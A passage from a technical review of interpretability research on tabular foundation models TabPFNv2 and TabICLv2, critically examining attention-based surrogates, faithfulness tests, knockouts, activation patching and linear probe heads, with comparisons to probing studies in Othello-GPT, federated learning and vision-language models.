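The study also reports that the largest weight averages 0.925, but that can't describe the same weights. If one row had a weight of 0.925 and 1,599 others shared the rest evenly, the entropy would be only 0.82. The 0.925 may be a maximum over several attention heads or query rows, in which case typical attention is less concentrated than that.

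The vote of a single attention head can also be a poor guide to the model's probabilities. On credit-g, the correlation between the two ranges from −0.43 to 0.95 across the six heads at layer 9, while the vote averaged over all six has a correlation of 0.97.

Distances between the layer 8 vectors explain about 48% of the variation in layer 9's attention weights, compared with 22% for distances between the raw rows. The model therefore seems to retrieve rows using a similarity it computes itself.

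### Agreement with the model's predictions

These are the shares of query rows on which the two members of each pair give the same answer:

| Pair | Same answer |
|---|---|
| TabICLv2 and neighbours on its final vectors | 93.6% |
| TabICLv2 and class means on its final vectors | 92.2% |
| TabPFNv2 and its layer 9 vote | 87.4% |
| TabPFNv2 and neighbours on its final vectors | 55.5% |
| TabPFNv2 and class means on its final vectors | 51.8% |
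| TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 | 93.4% |
| TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2's layer 9 vote | 86.2% |

Varying the number of neighbours from one to ten makes little difference. Agreement with the model's predictions stays at about 94% for TabICLv2 and between 53% and 57% for TabPFNv2. Predictions from neighbours in the raw columns match TabPFNv2's on 78% to 82% of rows, far more than predictions from neighbours in its own final vectors.

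Agreement also gives a minimum for how often a rule repeats the model's mistakes. TabICLv2 is wrong on 13.6% of query rows, and the neighbour rule disagrees with it on 6.4%, so the rule gives the same wrong answer as the model on at least 7.2% of rows, more than half of the model's errors. TabPFNv2 is wrong on 14.6% of rows, and the same calculation for its vote gives a minimum of only 2.0%.

But TabPFNv2 agrees with TabICLv2 almost as often as the neighbour rule does. Two good classifiers tend to agree because both are usually right and some rows mislead both. The 94% agreement is therefore weak evidence that the neighbour rule reproduces something specific to TabICLv2. Similarly, the vote from TabPFNv2 matches TabICLv2 nearly as often as it matches TabPFNv2. A stricter test would use only the rows where the two models disagree and check which model each rule agrees with.

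One table in the study shows neighbours at TabPFNv2's layer 9 agreeing with the model 54% to 56% of the time, but another shows about 77%. The lower figures are nearly identical to those for the final layer, so the first table may have used final-layer vectors by mistake. The higher figures are more consistent with the linear probe's accuracy at layer 9.

How to explain the fresh heads' results depends on which figure is correct. If it is 77%, neighbours work fairly well at layer 9 and lose about 21 pp by the final layer, much as the linear probe does between layers 10 and 11. Something in the last two blocks would then disrupt both trained and untrained readouts. If it is 55%, neighbours were already failing at a layer where the linear probe worked, and the two failures would need separate explanations.

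### The right answer with the wrong confidence

A model's decision includes a probability for each class, and a rule can reproduce the top class while getting the probabilities badly wrong. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability given to the chosen class, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

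$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall into bin $b$, and Biloš and colleagues use 15 bins. If the predictions in a bin have 80% confidence and are right 80% of the time, that bin adds nothing to the error.

| Model | Readout | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | Native head | 0.864 | 0.042 | 0.303 |
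| TabICLv2 | Class means | 0.854 | 0.463 | 1.058 |
| TabICLv2 | Neighbours | 0.856 | 0.115 | 2.840 |
| TabPFNv2 | Native head | 0.854 | 0.043 | 0.329 |
| TabPFNv2 | Vote | 0.804 | 0.201 | 0.625 |
| TabPFNv2 | Class means | 0.523 | 0.277 | 1.178 |
| TabPFNv2 | Neighbours | 0.547 | 0.371 | 9.715 |

On TabICLv2, class means are almost as accurate as the native head, but their calibration error is eleven times as high. Their confidence must be far too low, because a classifier that is right 85.4% of the time can be overconfident by at most 14.6 percentage points on average.

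The cause is probably the scale of the distances. To get probabilities, the study applies a softmax to the negative distances, or in another description to the negative squared distances. If the two class means are at distances of 1.0 and 1.4, the closer class gets a probability of only

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4}}\approx0.60$$

Multiplying both distances by ten raises this to 0.98 without changing the answer. Fitting one multiplier per dataset might therefore correct much of the calibration, but the rule would then have a fitted parameter. The poor calibration shows that this rule doesn't reproduce TabICLv2's probabilities, though the vectors may still contain the information needed to do so.

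If none of an example's five nearest neighbours belongs to its true class, the neighbour rule gives that class a probability of zero, which makes the log loss infinite. Software usually replaces the zero with a tiny number, and the average loss depends heavily on the number chosen.

### Four tests of a faithful surrogate

A surrogate is a simple rule that stands in for a model. Biloš and colleagues don't claim that their surrogates describe the internal computation, only that they reproduce the model's behaviour. They call one faithful if it passes four tests:

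1. The correlation between its probabilities and the model's is at least 0.85.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 pp of the model's.
3. Its answers agree with the model's beyond chance, with a Cohen's $\kappa$ of at least 0.8.
4. It still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names.

They report that the attention vote passes the tests jointly on 40 of 49 datasets for TabPFNv2, and that class means do so on 43 of 49 for TabICLv2. However, they break these counts down only for the first two tests.

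On the second test, the vote's gap on TabPFNv2 averages 5.0 pp over the 49 datasets, which exceeds the study's own limit for the average gap. The study still treats this vote as faithful, although it reports that Mitra's vote misses the same limit with a smaller gap of 4.5 pp. If TabPFNv2's gap is at most 3 pp on 40 datasets, it must average at least 13.9 pp on the other nine, so the vote fails badly on a minority of datasets.

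The first test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because correlation ignores scale. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 from the model correlate perfectly with 0.55 and 0.45 from the rule, so class means can pass despite their poor calibration.

Cohen's $\kappa$ in the third test corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In the dataset pc1, 93% of the rows belong to one class. Two classifiers that each randomly assign 93% of rows to this class would agree on 87% of them, so an agreement of 90% gives a $\kappa$ of only 0.23. With ten equally common classes, the same agreement gives a $\kappa$ of 0.89.

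With the vote's average agreement of 87.4%, $\kappa$ would reach 0.8 only if chance agreement were at most 0.37, but chance agreement is usually at least 0.5 in a two-class table. On steel-plates-fault, which has two classes, the vote matches TabPFNv2 on only 73% to 75% of rows in a separate experiment. The study marks the vote as passing the third test on tables with few classes but gives no values of $\kappa$.

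The fourth test differs from the experiment offered as evidence for it. The study's example of the test is to make attention uniform everywhere except layer 9 and check whether the vote still matches the model. The reported intervention makes layer 9 uniform, which tests whether the model needs that layer, not whether the vote is a sufficient description. For class means on TabICLv2, the study lists no intervention as evidence, only that other rules fail there.

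The vote also matches TabPFNv2's probabilities less closely as the number of classes grows. The average correlation is 0.93 for two classes, 0.88 for three to eight and 0.80 for ten. Biloš and colleagues suggest that the MLPs in layers 9 to 11 supply what the vote misses on tables with many classes.

The vote's correlation depends on more than the number of classes. It is 0.97 on MIC, which has eight classes but 85% of its rows in one of them. It is only 0.50 on analcatdata_dmft, which has six classes. TabPFNv2's accuracy there is 0.216, so its probabilities are probably almost flat, which leaves little variation for any rule to match.

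## Interventions inside the network

Readouts show what one can extract from a vector. Finding out what the prediction depends on requires changing something inside the network and running the remaining layers as usual.

Biloš and colleagues intervene inside the network by flattening attention weights, disabling single components (knockouts), and copying vectors from a normal run into a corrupted one (activation patching). The results bear on their claim that TabPFNv2 forms its prediction at layer 9, two blocks before the vectors on which newly trained heads fail.

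### Forced uniform attention

Forced uniform attention gives all $n$ context rows the same weight, so a query row receives the plain average of their vectors $v_i$ instead of a sum weighted by $\alpha_i$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i v_i\;\longrightarrow\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

Every query row now receives the same vector. It can still carry the class frequencies, but not which context rows resemble a particular query. On credit-g, the test at layer 9 works like this:

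1. Run the table through layers 0 to 8 as usual.
2. At layer 9, give each of the 800 context rows a weight of 1/800.
3. Run the rest of the network and the native head as usual.
4. Compare the accuracy on the 200 query rows with that of the intact model.

This lowers TabPFNv2's accuracy from 0.874 to 0.488 across ten datasets. Layers 10 and 11 still compute their own attention weights, but they don't make up for the loss. The effect depends on the layer's six attention heads together, since disabling any one of them lowers accuracy by at most 3.9 percentage points. Biloš and colleagues note that 0.488 matches the score for always predicting the most common class, but the match is only approximate because their figure for that baseline (0.498) is an average over all 49 datasets.

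TabICLv2 is much less sensitive. Flattening its first block costs 2.3 pp and its last block 0.2 pp, and no pair of neighbouring blocks costs more than 3.9 pp on average. Larger groups matter more:

| Blocks of TabICLv2 with uniform attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.862 |
| First six | 0.789 |
| Last six | 0.737 |
| All twelve | 0.572 |

Damaging the two halves separately causes drops of 7.3 and 12.5 pp, which add up to 19.8 pp, but damaging both at once causes a drop of 29.0 pp. Each half can therefore partly compensate for damage to the other.

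The intervention changes the two models by different amounts, which makes the contrast between them harder to interpret. At layer 9, TabPFNv2 concentrates its attention on the equivalent of about six rows, so giving every row equal weight is a drastic change. TabICLv2 has no layer with such sharp attention. In its regression version, the average attention entropy never falls below 6.53 nats, equivalent to about 685 equally weighted rows.

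Broad attention can still be essential. Flattening attention in the first block of that regression model lowers its $R^2$ from 0.805 to 0.029, while flattening it in the last block leaves $R^2$ at 0.801. TabPFNv2, by contrast, depends less on layer 9 for regression than for classification. Uniform attention at that layer lowers the regression version's $R^2$ only from 0.789 to 0.585.

Accuracy after an intervention also depends on how later layers process vectors unlike those seen in training. When Biloš and colleagues disabled row attention throughout Mitra, its accuracy on the three-class dataset balance-scale fell from 0.954 to 0.080, far below the 0.46 that a model would get by always predicting the most common class. The rarest class makes up about 8% of the rows, so the damaged model probably predicted that class every time. An intervention can therefore bias a model's predictions as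 well as remove information.

### Kept and retrained probes

If accuracy drops after a knockout, the component may have supplied class information, or it may only have put that information into a form that later layers can use. Biloš and colleagues try to separate these possibilities with two linear probes:

1. Fit a probe to the intact model's vectors at some layer.
2. Disable a component and run the same tables again.
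3. Score the old probe on the new vectors without changing it. This is the kept probe.
4. Fit a new probe to the damaged model's vectors and score it. This is the retrained probe.

Suppose the damage multiplies every vector by an invertible matrix $R$, so that $h'=Rh$. The kept probe then computes $WRh$ instead of $Wh$, and these scores may be useless. A retrained probe can learn $W'=WR^{-1}$, which gives $W'h'=Wh$, the same scores as before the damage. So if the kept probe fails and the retrained one succeeds, the class information is still there in a different form. If both fail, the information may be gone, or retraining may have missed it.

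These are the results for disabling each of the three blocks that process the columns in TabICLv2:

| Disabled column block | Native accuracy | Kept, main stack's input | Retrained, main stack's input | Kept, final layer | Retrained, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| First | 0.836 | 0.583 | 0.787 | 0.827 | 0.824 |
| Second | 0.849 | 0.655 | 0.806 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
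| Last | 0.583 | 0.555 | 0.752 | 0.704 | 0.602 |

Removing the last column block lowers the accuracy of the retrained probe at the main stack's input by 6 percentage points and that of the kept probe by 26. Most of the class information has survived in a changed form. The model's own accuracy falls to 0.583, well below the 0.752 that a linear probe reaches on the vectors entering the stack, so the later layers can't make good use of the remaining information.

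The kept probe alone would not justify that conclusion. When the first column block is disabled, the probe's score falls almost as far, to 0.583, yet the model loses only 2.8 percentage points. The later layers can evidently use vectors that the kept probe cannot.

A native head can also fail to use information present in the final layer. Without the last column block, the kept linear probe is 12 pp more accurate than the native head on the same final vectors. It is also 15 pp more accurate than the corresponding kept probe at the stack's input, which suggests that the main stack repairs part of the damage.

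For TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues give the accuracy of kept probes after disabling block 0 or block 9:

| Layer | Intact model | Block 0 disabled | Block 9 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.470 | 0.313 | 0.470 |
| 9 | 0.780 | 0.404 | 0.451 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.499 | 0.496 |
| 11 | 0.602 | 0.321 | 0.515 |

They conclude that block 0 sets up a coordinate system that later blocks depend on, and that block 9 arranges the classes in the form the readout requires.

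For block 0, the evidence that class information survives is weaker than their summary suggests. They report that a retrained probe also loses about 40 percentage points, which would put it at about 0.38 at layer 9. That is better than picking a class at random, but no better than the kept probe and well below the majority baseline of 0.498. Unlike in TabICLv2, the comparison therefore doesn't show that the information survived in a changed form.

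Disabling the MLP in block 9 while leaving its attention intact reportedly caused a loss of only 6.3 percentage points with a retrained probe, on 11 datasets. If the figure is right, attention brings in most of the class information at layer 9, and the MLP mainly changes how that information is represented.

But it is unclear where these losses were measured. Biloš and colleagues say that they retrained the probes at layer 9, yet they also report losses of 1.5 and 2.9 pp from disabling the MLPs in blocks 10 and 11. Those blocks run after layer 9, so disabling them can't change the vectors there. The losses may instead have been measured at the end of the network, perhaps even in the model's own accuracy.

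### Is layer 9 where TabPFNv2 decides?

The collapse under uniform attention shows that the model needs layer 9's normal attention weights. But disabling an MLP also lowered TabPFNv2's own accuracy on the same ten datasets, from 0.874 to 0.415, and Biloš and colleagues report a similar collapse for every block. They conclude that layer 9's attention is necessary but not sufficient to determine the prediction.

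Disabling the MLP in block 10 or 11 would be the clearest example, because it can't alter the attention weights at layer 9. A vote based on those weights would be as accurate as before. If the model's own accuracy fell by more than half, the vote would no longer describe the model's behaviour.

However, the 0.415 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. It is a single figure for twelve knockouts. In the patching experiment, disabling block 0 reduced accuracy from the same baseline to 0.443. Since disabling block 0 does the most damage in the other tests, the average over all blocks should be higher than 0.443. According to the study's discussion, knockouts also do little damage at almost every layer.

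The 0.415 may come from disabling all twelve MLPs at once. If so, attention would still not be sufficient on its own, but the result would not show that any particular MLP is essential.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues found much more tolerance for missing layers when they skipped whole layers, including the attention steps, in six tabular models. Skipping an early layer reduced performance the most, while skipping a middle or late one reduced it little or not at all. They then tracked the prediction through the remaining layers with separately trained decoders. Performance often fell just after the skipped layer and then recovered, most clearly in TabPFNv2. Because of this recovery, called self-repair, a small drop after a component is removed doesn't prove that the component did nothing.

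Their result conflicts with the idea that TabPFNv2 can't predict without layer 9. The type of intervention may explain the difference. Skipping a layer leaves the query vectors unchanged, whereas uniform attention adds the same average to all of them, which could disrupt later layers.

The measure could also matter, because the main experiments by Rezaei Balef and colleagues use binary tables and AUROC instead of accuracy. As in the earlier toy case, a shift towards one class could greatly reduce accuracy while leaving AUROC unchanged. Applying both interventions to the same tables and reporting both measures would show which explanation is right.

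The same group also trained small models with an architecture similar to TabPFNv2's. A model that applied one layer six times performed almost identically to a model with six different layers, while a single pass through one layer did much worse. Because the repeated layer uses the same weights each time, none of them can be reserved for a deciding step at a particular depth. Good predictions at that scale therefore don't require such a step, though TabPFNv2 could still have one.

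In simple regression problems, the answer can be decoded well before layer 9. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* applied TabPFNv2 to formulas such as $z=a\cdot b+c$ and found that a linear probe could read $z$ from the label token by layer 5. The model's own output layer, applied to intermediate vectors, gave the right answer only from about layer 7 or 8. The study did not intervene in the network, so it can't show whether the prediction depends on the early signal.

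The depth also fits Biloš and colleagues' finding that, in regression, TabPFNv2's attention is usually sharpest at layers 6 and 7. They report that a 2025 study by Jingnan Hu and Sina Ghelichi maps the separation of signal from noise in TabPFNv2's late layers on synthetic tasks. That result is compatible with a late readout but isn't specific to layer 9.

Class information becomes easy to read at layer 9 of TabPFNv2's classifier, and flattening that layer's attention greatly harms the model. The evidence that a single layer decides the prediction is weaker, because the prediction also depends on other layers and the model can often recover from losing one.

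### Full recovery in activation patching

Activation patching starts from a normal run and a corrupted one, and tests which vectors can restore the normal result:

1. Run the model normally and save its vectors.
2. Corrupt the run, for example by shuffling the context labels.
3. At one site, overwrite the corrupted vectors with the saved ones.
4. Run the remaining layers and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns.

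If $A$ stands for accuracy, the recovery is

$$\frac{A_{\text{patched}}-A_{\text{corrupt}}}{A_{\text{normal}}-A_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

On ten datasets, shuffling the labels lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy from 0.874 to 0.497. Patching block 0, 5 or 9 restored it to 0.874 in each case, so full recovery does not single out one block as the location of the decision.

The result follows from the design. Let $H_\ell$ be all the vectors after block $\ell$, and let $F_\ell$ be the rest of the network, which computes the predictions from them. Patching replaces $H_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}$ with $H_\ell^{\text{normal}}$, so the output is

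$$F_\ell(H_\ell^{\text{normal}}),$$

which is exactly the output of the normal run. This holds at every block, even in a network with random weights, as long as the later layers receive nothing except the patched vectors. Biloš and colleagues give essentially this explanation in their regression appendix, although they introduce the classification experiment as a way to localise the corruption.

In TabICLv2, patching failed at one site, the output of the last column block. Shuffling the labels lowered accuracy from 0.891 to 0.502, and restoring this output raised it only to 0.538. Biloš and colleagues attribute this to the block's role as a compression bottleneck.

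A simpler explanation is that TabICLv2 receives the context labels a second time at the entrance to its main stack. A patch before that point restores the column block's output, but the shuffled labels then enter again. The low recovery therefore suggests that the second label input largely determines the prediction, and it provides little evidence about compression.

### Patching smaller parts

Patches can locate something if they replace only part of the network's state. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied patching to the regression version of TabPFN-2.5, a newer model with 18 layers. Whole-layer patches again gave about 100% recovery at every layer. The researchers take this as a sign of a highly distributed representation, but the same identity guarantees the recovery.

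They then patched the output of the within-row attention step, one cell at a time. Their tables followed $y=a\cdot b+c$, and the corruption changed $b$. Patching the label cell restored almost nothing in the early layers but about 100% at the last layer. The effect of $b$ on the prediction therefore reaches the label cell late, which is evidence from a related model that supports the late-layer account.

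In another test with a single query row, Gupta and colleagues patched each of 265 token positions in turn. Only patching the query's label token, which is the native head's input, restored the whole prediction.

Knocking out the label cell's attention output at layer 5 changed the average prediction from 4.12 to −0.32, although patching that output had little effect in early layers. A patch restores only what the change to $b$ had altered, while a knockout removes everything the step contributes. A layer can therefore be essential even if a particular piece of information doesn't arrive there.

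The most important layer also changes with the task. For $y=a\cdot b+c$, disabling one of the three attention heads did the most harm at layer 0, while patching it helped most at layer 6. For the square of the sum of 50 features, disabling that head did the most harm at layer 16. These results cover only two synthetic formulas, and the attention heads compare cells within a row, unlike the row attention at TabPFNv2's layer 9.

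A second attention head at layer 0 was about as selective as this one, but disabling it had almost no effect. Sharp attention is therefore poor evidence of importance unless an intervention confirms it. In TabPFNv2's layer 9, too, the uniform-attention result is stronger evidence than the sharpness.

Gupta and colleagues found the same problem with a direction that looked meaningful. They computed it by averaging the difference between layer 0 vectors from tables with and without the product $a\cdot b$. Estimates from two separate samples had a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the direction was fairly stable. But adding it to the vectors barely changed the predictions at any strength tested. Adding random directions also had little effect.

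### The last block and the fresh-head gap

The interventions at layer 9 can't explain why fresh heads fail at layer 11, because a linear probe on the intact model still works well at layer 10 (0.798).

Skipping block 11 would be a more direct test. Each block adds its output to the vectors it receives, so without block 11 the native head would receive layer 10's vectors. Rezaei Balef and colleagues report that removing the last layer generally does less harm in tabular models than in language models. If TabPFNv2 kept most of its normal accuracy of 0.854, the fresh linear head would trail the native head by only about 6 pp on the same vectors. Most of the original gap would then come from a change in block 11 that adds little to the native head's accuracy.

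The probes in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* also do worse at TabPFNv2's last layer, even though the study trained and tested them on query rows. The difference between context and query rows can't explain that drop, which suggests that the last block changes the query vectors themselves in a way that makes them harder to read.

The clue comes from synthetic regression, where the model has different weights and a different output. In classification, Ye and colleagues' out-of-fold heads ranked slightly ahead of the native head on final-layer vectors, which suggests the opposite. The row explanation therefore remains plausible for the classifier.

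One could test this by changing a context row's own label and recording how its final vector moves, which would give the direction that encodes the copy of the label. One would then remove this direction from all the final vectors and retrain the fresh head. In the earlier toy case, removing it leaves only the coordinate that classifies every query row correctly.

The native head should receive the same altered query vectors. If its accuracy stayed the same while the fresh head's rose, the label copy would be a cause of the gap. If its accuracy fell, the model would be using the same direction for the given label of a context row and the predicted label of a query row, so removing the copy would also remove part of the decision.

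## Fresh heads in vision, language and other models

Retrained heads work well in several recent studies of vision and language models, and some beat the model's own output by more than 20 percentage points, so the fresh head's failure on TabPFNv2 needs explaining. In a well-known older case, one kind of head failed because of the choice of labels.

### The labels in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves alone. They then trained probes on its internal vectors to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and MLP probes did well, which suggested that the network stored the board in a non-linear form.

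In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg kept the linear probe but changed the labels to whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes worked with these labels.

The reason is the XOR problem from the theory of usable information. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black, is

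$$c=m\,p$$

If the vectors store $m$ and $p$ along separate directions, a linear head can read either one but can't compute their product, whereas an MLP can.

TabPFNv2's gap looks different, since adding a hidden layer closed only about 6% of it. Renaming a table's classes would not explain the gap either, because the new names apply to every row and a linear head only has to reorder its weights. The Othello problem arises when a second variable changes what the vector means from one example to the next. In a table, that variable could be whether a row is a context row or a query row. But a head trained only on context rows has no query rows from which to learn the correction, even if it is a large MLP.

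### Head size and the number of labels

*TRL-BENCH* (Pang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 models that turn tables into vectors. For each supervised task, it trains a linear head and an MLP with 256 hidden units, then averages the two scores. The paper reports that the results are robust to the MLP's size and depth. Averaging makes the ranking of models depend less on the choice of head, but it hides whether the hidden layer helped on a particular model.

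Their row test covers 50 tables with 123 target columns, 77 of them for classification. They remove all the targets before running a model, so no vector contains its own row's label. They score classification partly by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 combines the share of its rows that a head labels correctly with the share of the head's predictions of that class that are correct. Heads score 0.671 on TabICL's vectors and 0.621 on TabPFN's, compared with an average of 0.614 over 14 models.

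The two model families are therefore only 5 points apart, compared with about 25 for the heads of Biloš and colleagues. The smaller gap fits the row explanation, because the training and test rows are alike here. But the models also received no true labels to predict from, so the test would miss any problem that appears only when TabPFN encodes a prediction. The two gaps are even less comparable because they use different measures.

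A more flexible readout can also lose to a linear one when labels are scarce. Qiao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RoFE*, started from frozen image vectors produced by DINOv3, a pretrained vision network. They compared a linear head with a method called CoMET, which compresses the vectors by principal component analysis (PCA) and gives them to a tabular foundation model as an ordinary table. These are the average AUROC scores, times 100, over 24 image tasks:

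| Labelled images per class | Linear head | PCA and tabular model | PCA, rotation and tabular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.1 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| 25 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 74.8 |
| 100 | 78.2 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| 500 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| All available | 81.9 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

The tabular model needs about 100 labels per class to catch up with the linear head. Qiao and colleagues traced this to the scaling of the inputs, a more specific cause than overfitting.

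PCA replaces the original columns with new ones along the directions in which the vectors vary most. If $X$ holds the $n$ centred vectors and $X=U\Sigma V^\top$ is its singular value decomposition, the new columns are $U\Sigma$. The tabular model then standardises each column, which divides out the singular values in $\Sigma$ and leaves $\sqrt n\,U$. If PCA keeps all $n-1$ directions, $UU^\top=I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, and the squared distance between any two labelled rows is

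$$n\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)+n\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)+2=2n$$

With 50 labelled images, every pair of images is at distance 10, whether or not they share a class. Qiao and colleagues fix this by randomly rotating the PCA columns before the model standardises them. Each new column mixes high- and low-variance directions, so the columns have similar variances and standardising them barely changes the distances. The rotation adds no trained weights, yet it removes the linear head's advantage on these tasks. On one set of text vectors from the E5 encoder, the linear head is still slightly ahead at 10 labels per class (69.3 against 68.9).

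Whitening frozen vectors this way before fitting a head can cause the same collapse when there are fewer rows than vector entries. A poor score would then reflect the preprocessing rather than the representation.

In these image tasks the best readout changed with the number of labels, which the switching code of Li and colleagues allows for. With $K$ readouts, the code assumes after $t$ examples that the best one changes with probability

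$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{m-1}{t}$$

where $m-1$ is the expected number of changes. Changes become less likely as examples accumulate, and the code yields a probability for each readout at every sample size.

With two readouts, one switch and 800 labels, their bound on the loss added by switching is $2\ln2+\ln800\approx8.1$ nats, or only about 0.01 nats per label. Applied to the context rows of a table, the method could show whether an MLP was about to overtake a linear head when the labels ran out, but it would need out-of-fold vectors.

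### Heads that weigh many tokens

A head can also fail because it gets only one vector when the information is spread over several. Image transformers split a picture into patches and keep a vector, called a token, for each. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) argues that a linear probe on a single summary token underestimates networks trained to fill in missing patches, because this training doesn't push the network to gather information into one token.

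Averaging the patches is a crude remedy. If 10 of 196 patches show the object, they contribute only about 5% of the average. An attentive probe learns the weights instead. With the tokens as the columns of $X$, the paper's version learns $M$ query vectors $u_j$ and computes

$$a_j=\mathrm{softmax}(X^\top u_j),\qquad y_j=W_jXa_j$$

Each $a_j$ contains one weight per token, and a linear classifier takes the concatenated vectors $y_1,\dots,y_M$ as input. If every $u_j$ is zero, all tokens get equal weight, so the family includes plain averaging. A query that matches one token strongly puts nearly all the weight on that token.

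Learning the queries directly also keeps the probe small. With tokens of width 768 and 12 queries, the attention part has 9,216 weights, compared with 590,592 for a standard design that also learns a projection of the tokens. Neither count includes the matrices $W_j$, which both designs need. According to the paper, its probe consistently beats linear probing across several benchmarks and kinds of pretraining.

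On TabPFNv2, an attentive head could take all the tokens of a row, so the researchers would not have to worry about extracting the wrong one. But training it on ordinary context rows could make matters worse, because training would shift the attention weights toward the label token, which differs most between context and query rows.

### A fresh head that repairs a classifier

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay with separate clients. In *FedAvg*, the standard method, each client trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a server averages the copies' weights. The shared model performs worse when the clients have data from different classes. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) tests whether the averaging damages the representation or the head.

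The main experiment used ten clients, a small convolutional network and CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. After 100 rounds of averaging, the researchers froze the network and trained a new linear head on the full training set. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the native head on 200 images, 20 from each class.

| Difference between clients | Native head (%) | Fresh linear head (%) | Native head after fine-tuning (%) |
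|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 68.5 | 65.9 |
| Mild | 63.8 | 67.5 | 64.0 |
| Strong | 55.5 | 66.9 | 60.9 |
| Severe | 43.1 | 64.7 | 53.3 |

When clients differ severely, the fresh head beats the native one by about 22 pp. Both heads are linear and take the same vectors, so the gap comes from the native head's averaged weights, which are a poor choice for that representation. Without differences between clients, the fresh head matches the native one almost exactly, as it does on TabICLv2.

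The paper takes the fine-tuned head's remaining 15-point deficit as evidence that the representation has also deteriorated. The fresh head loses only 3.8 points between the first row and the last, which suggests much less damage. Most of the 15 points probably reflect the small amount of fine-tuning, which was five passes over 200 images for a head with 40,970 weights and biases.

The study also looks for small subnetworks that suffice for one class. The one for cats is right on 100% of cat pictures, although the full network never recognises a cat. This is weaker evidence than the fresh head provides, because the score covers only cat pictures, so a subnetwork that labels every picture "cat" would also score 100%.

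### Answers and hidden states in vision-language models

A language model's native output is a choice of the next word, and the developers never trained that output specifically for the task in a probing study. A fresh head trained on thousands of labelled examples therefore starts with an advantage over it.

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, asked three vision-language models yes-or-no questions about images and documents. For each layer, they trained linear probes on about 75,000 to 100,000 examples. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL 32B, where guessing would score 50%:

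| Task | Model's own answer (%) | Best probe (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 67.96 | 92.78 | 24.82 |
| Spelling of a word | 54.43 | 79.84 | 25.41 |
| Parts of a document | 66.50 | 92.89 | 26.39 |
| Comparisons in a chart | 63.34 | 70.48 | 7.14 |

The best layer was often an intermediate one, so the comparison varies the layer as well as the head. Probes on the average of the image tokens stayed close to 50% in most cases. Averaging may have diluted the relevant patches. The image also came before the question, so its tokens could not reflect the question. An attentive probe could fix the dilution, but not the lack of information about the question.

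The size of the differences is hard to interpret because Kawasaki and colleagues kept only examples that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, got wrong. This probably lowers the larger model's accuracy too, because related models tend to share mistakes. The filtering may also help the probe. If they filtered on the yes-or-no questions themselves, the right answer was always the opposite of the smaller model's. A probe could then detect which wrong answer such a model tends to give and reverse it. Scoring the same probes on unfiltered questions would show how much the filtering matters.

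Fine-tuning narrows the differences without removing them. After Kawasaki and colleagues trained all the language layers on the colour task, the model answered 92.29% of the questions correctly and the best probe reached 96.60%. Much of the original difference on colours therefore came from the lack of training on that task. On spelling, the model still trailed the best probe by 16 points.

Training only the upper layers and the output layer barely improved the model's accuracy on colours, which rose to 68.60%, while a probe still reached 93.12%. In the federated classifier, adjusting the head alone recovered about half of what a fresh head could. A poor output layer is therefore a less convincing explanation for the gap on colours, although a very small learning rate may have limited what the upper layers could learn.

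### Geometric constraints and random weights

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) add a control that the document study lacks. They gave eight language models text descriptions of technical drawings, with lines and circles listed as numbers. One task was to choose the relation between two elements, such as "parallel" or "tangent", from eight options. A second was to classify a whole drawing as having too few constraints, the right number or too many.

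They trained linear heads on the pretrained models and on copies with random weights. The table gives macro-F1, with ranges over the eight models:

| Readout | Relation between two elements | Status of the whole drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear head on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Boosted trees on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear head, random weights | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
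| Linear head, pretrained weights | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

On the second task, heads on an untrained network score nearly as well as heads on a pretrained one. Pretraining accounts for only about a tenth of the pretrained heads' advantage over guessing, compared with about a third on the first task. A random network still mixes its inputs non-linearly in many ways, and a linear head can pick out useful combinations. Without this baseline, a score above 0.7 would look impressive. The fresh heads on TabICLv2 have no such baseline.

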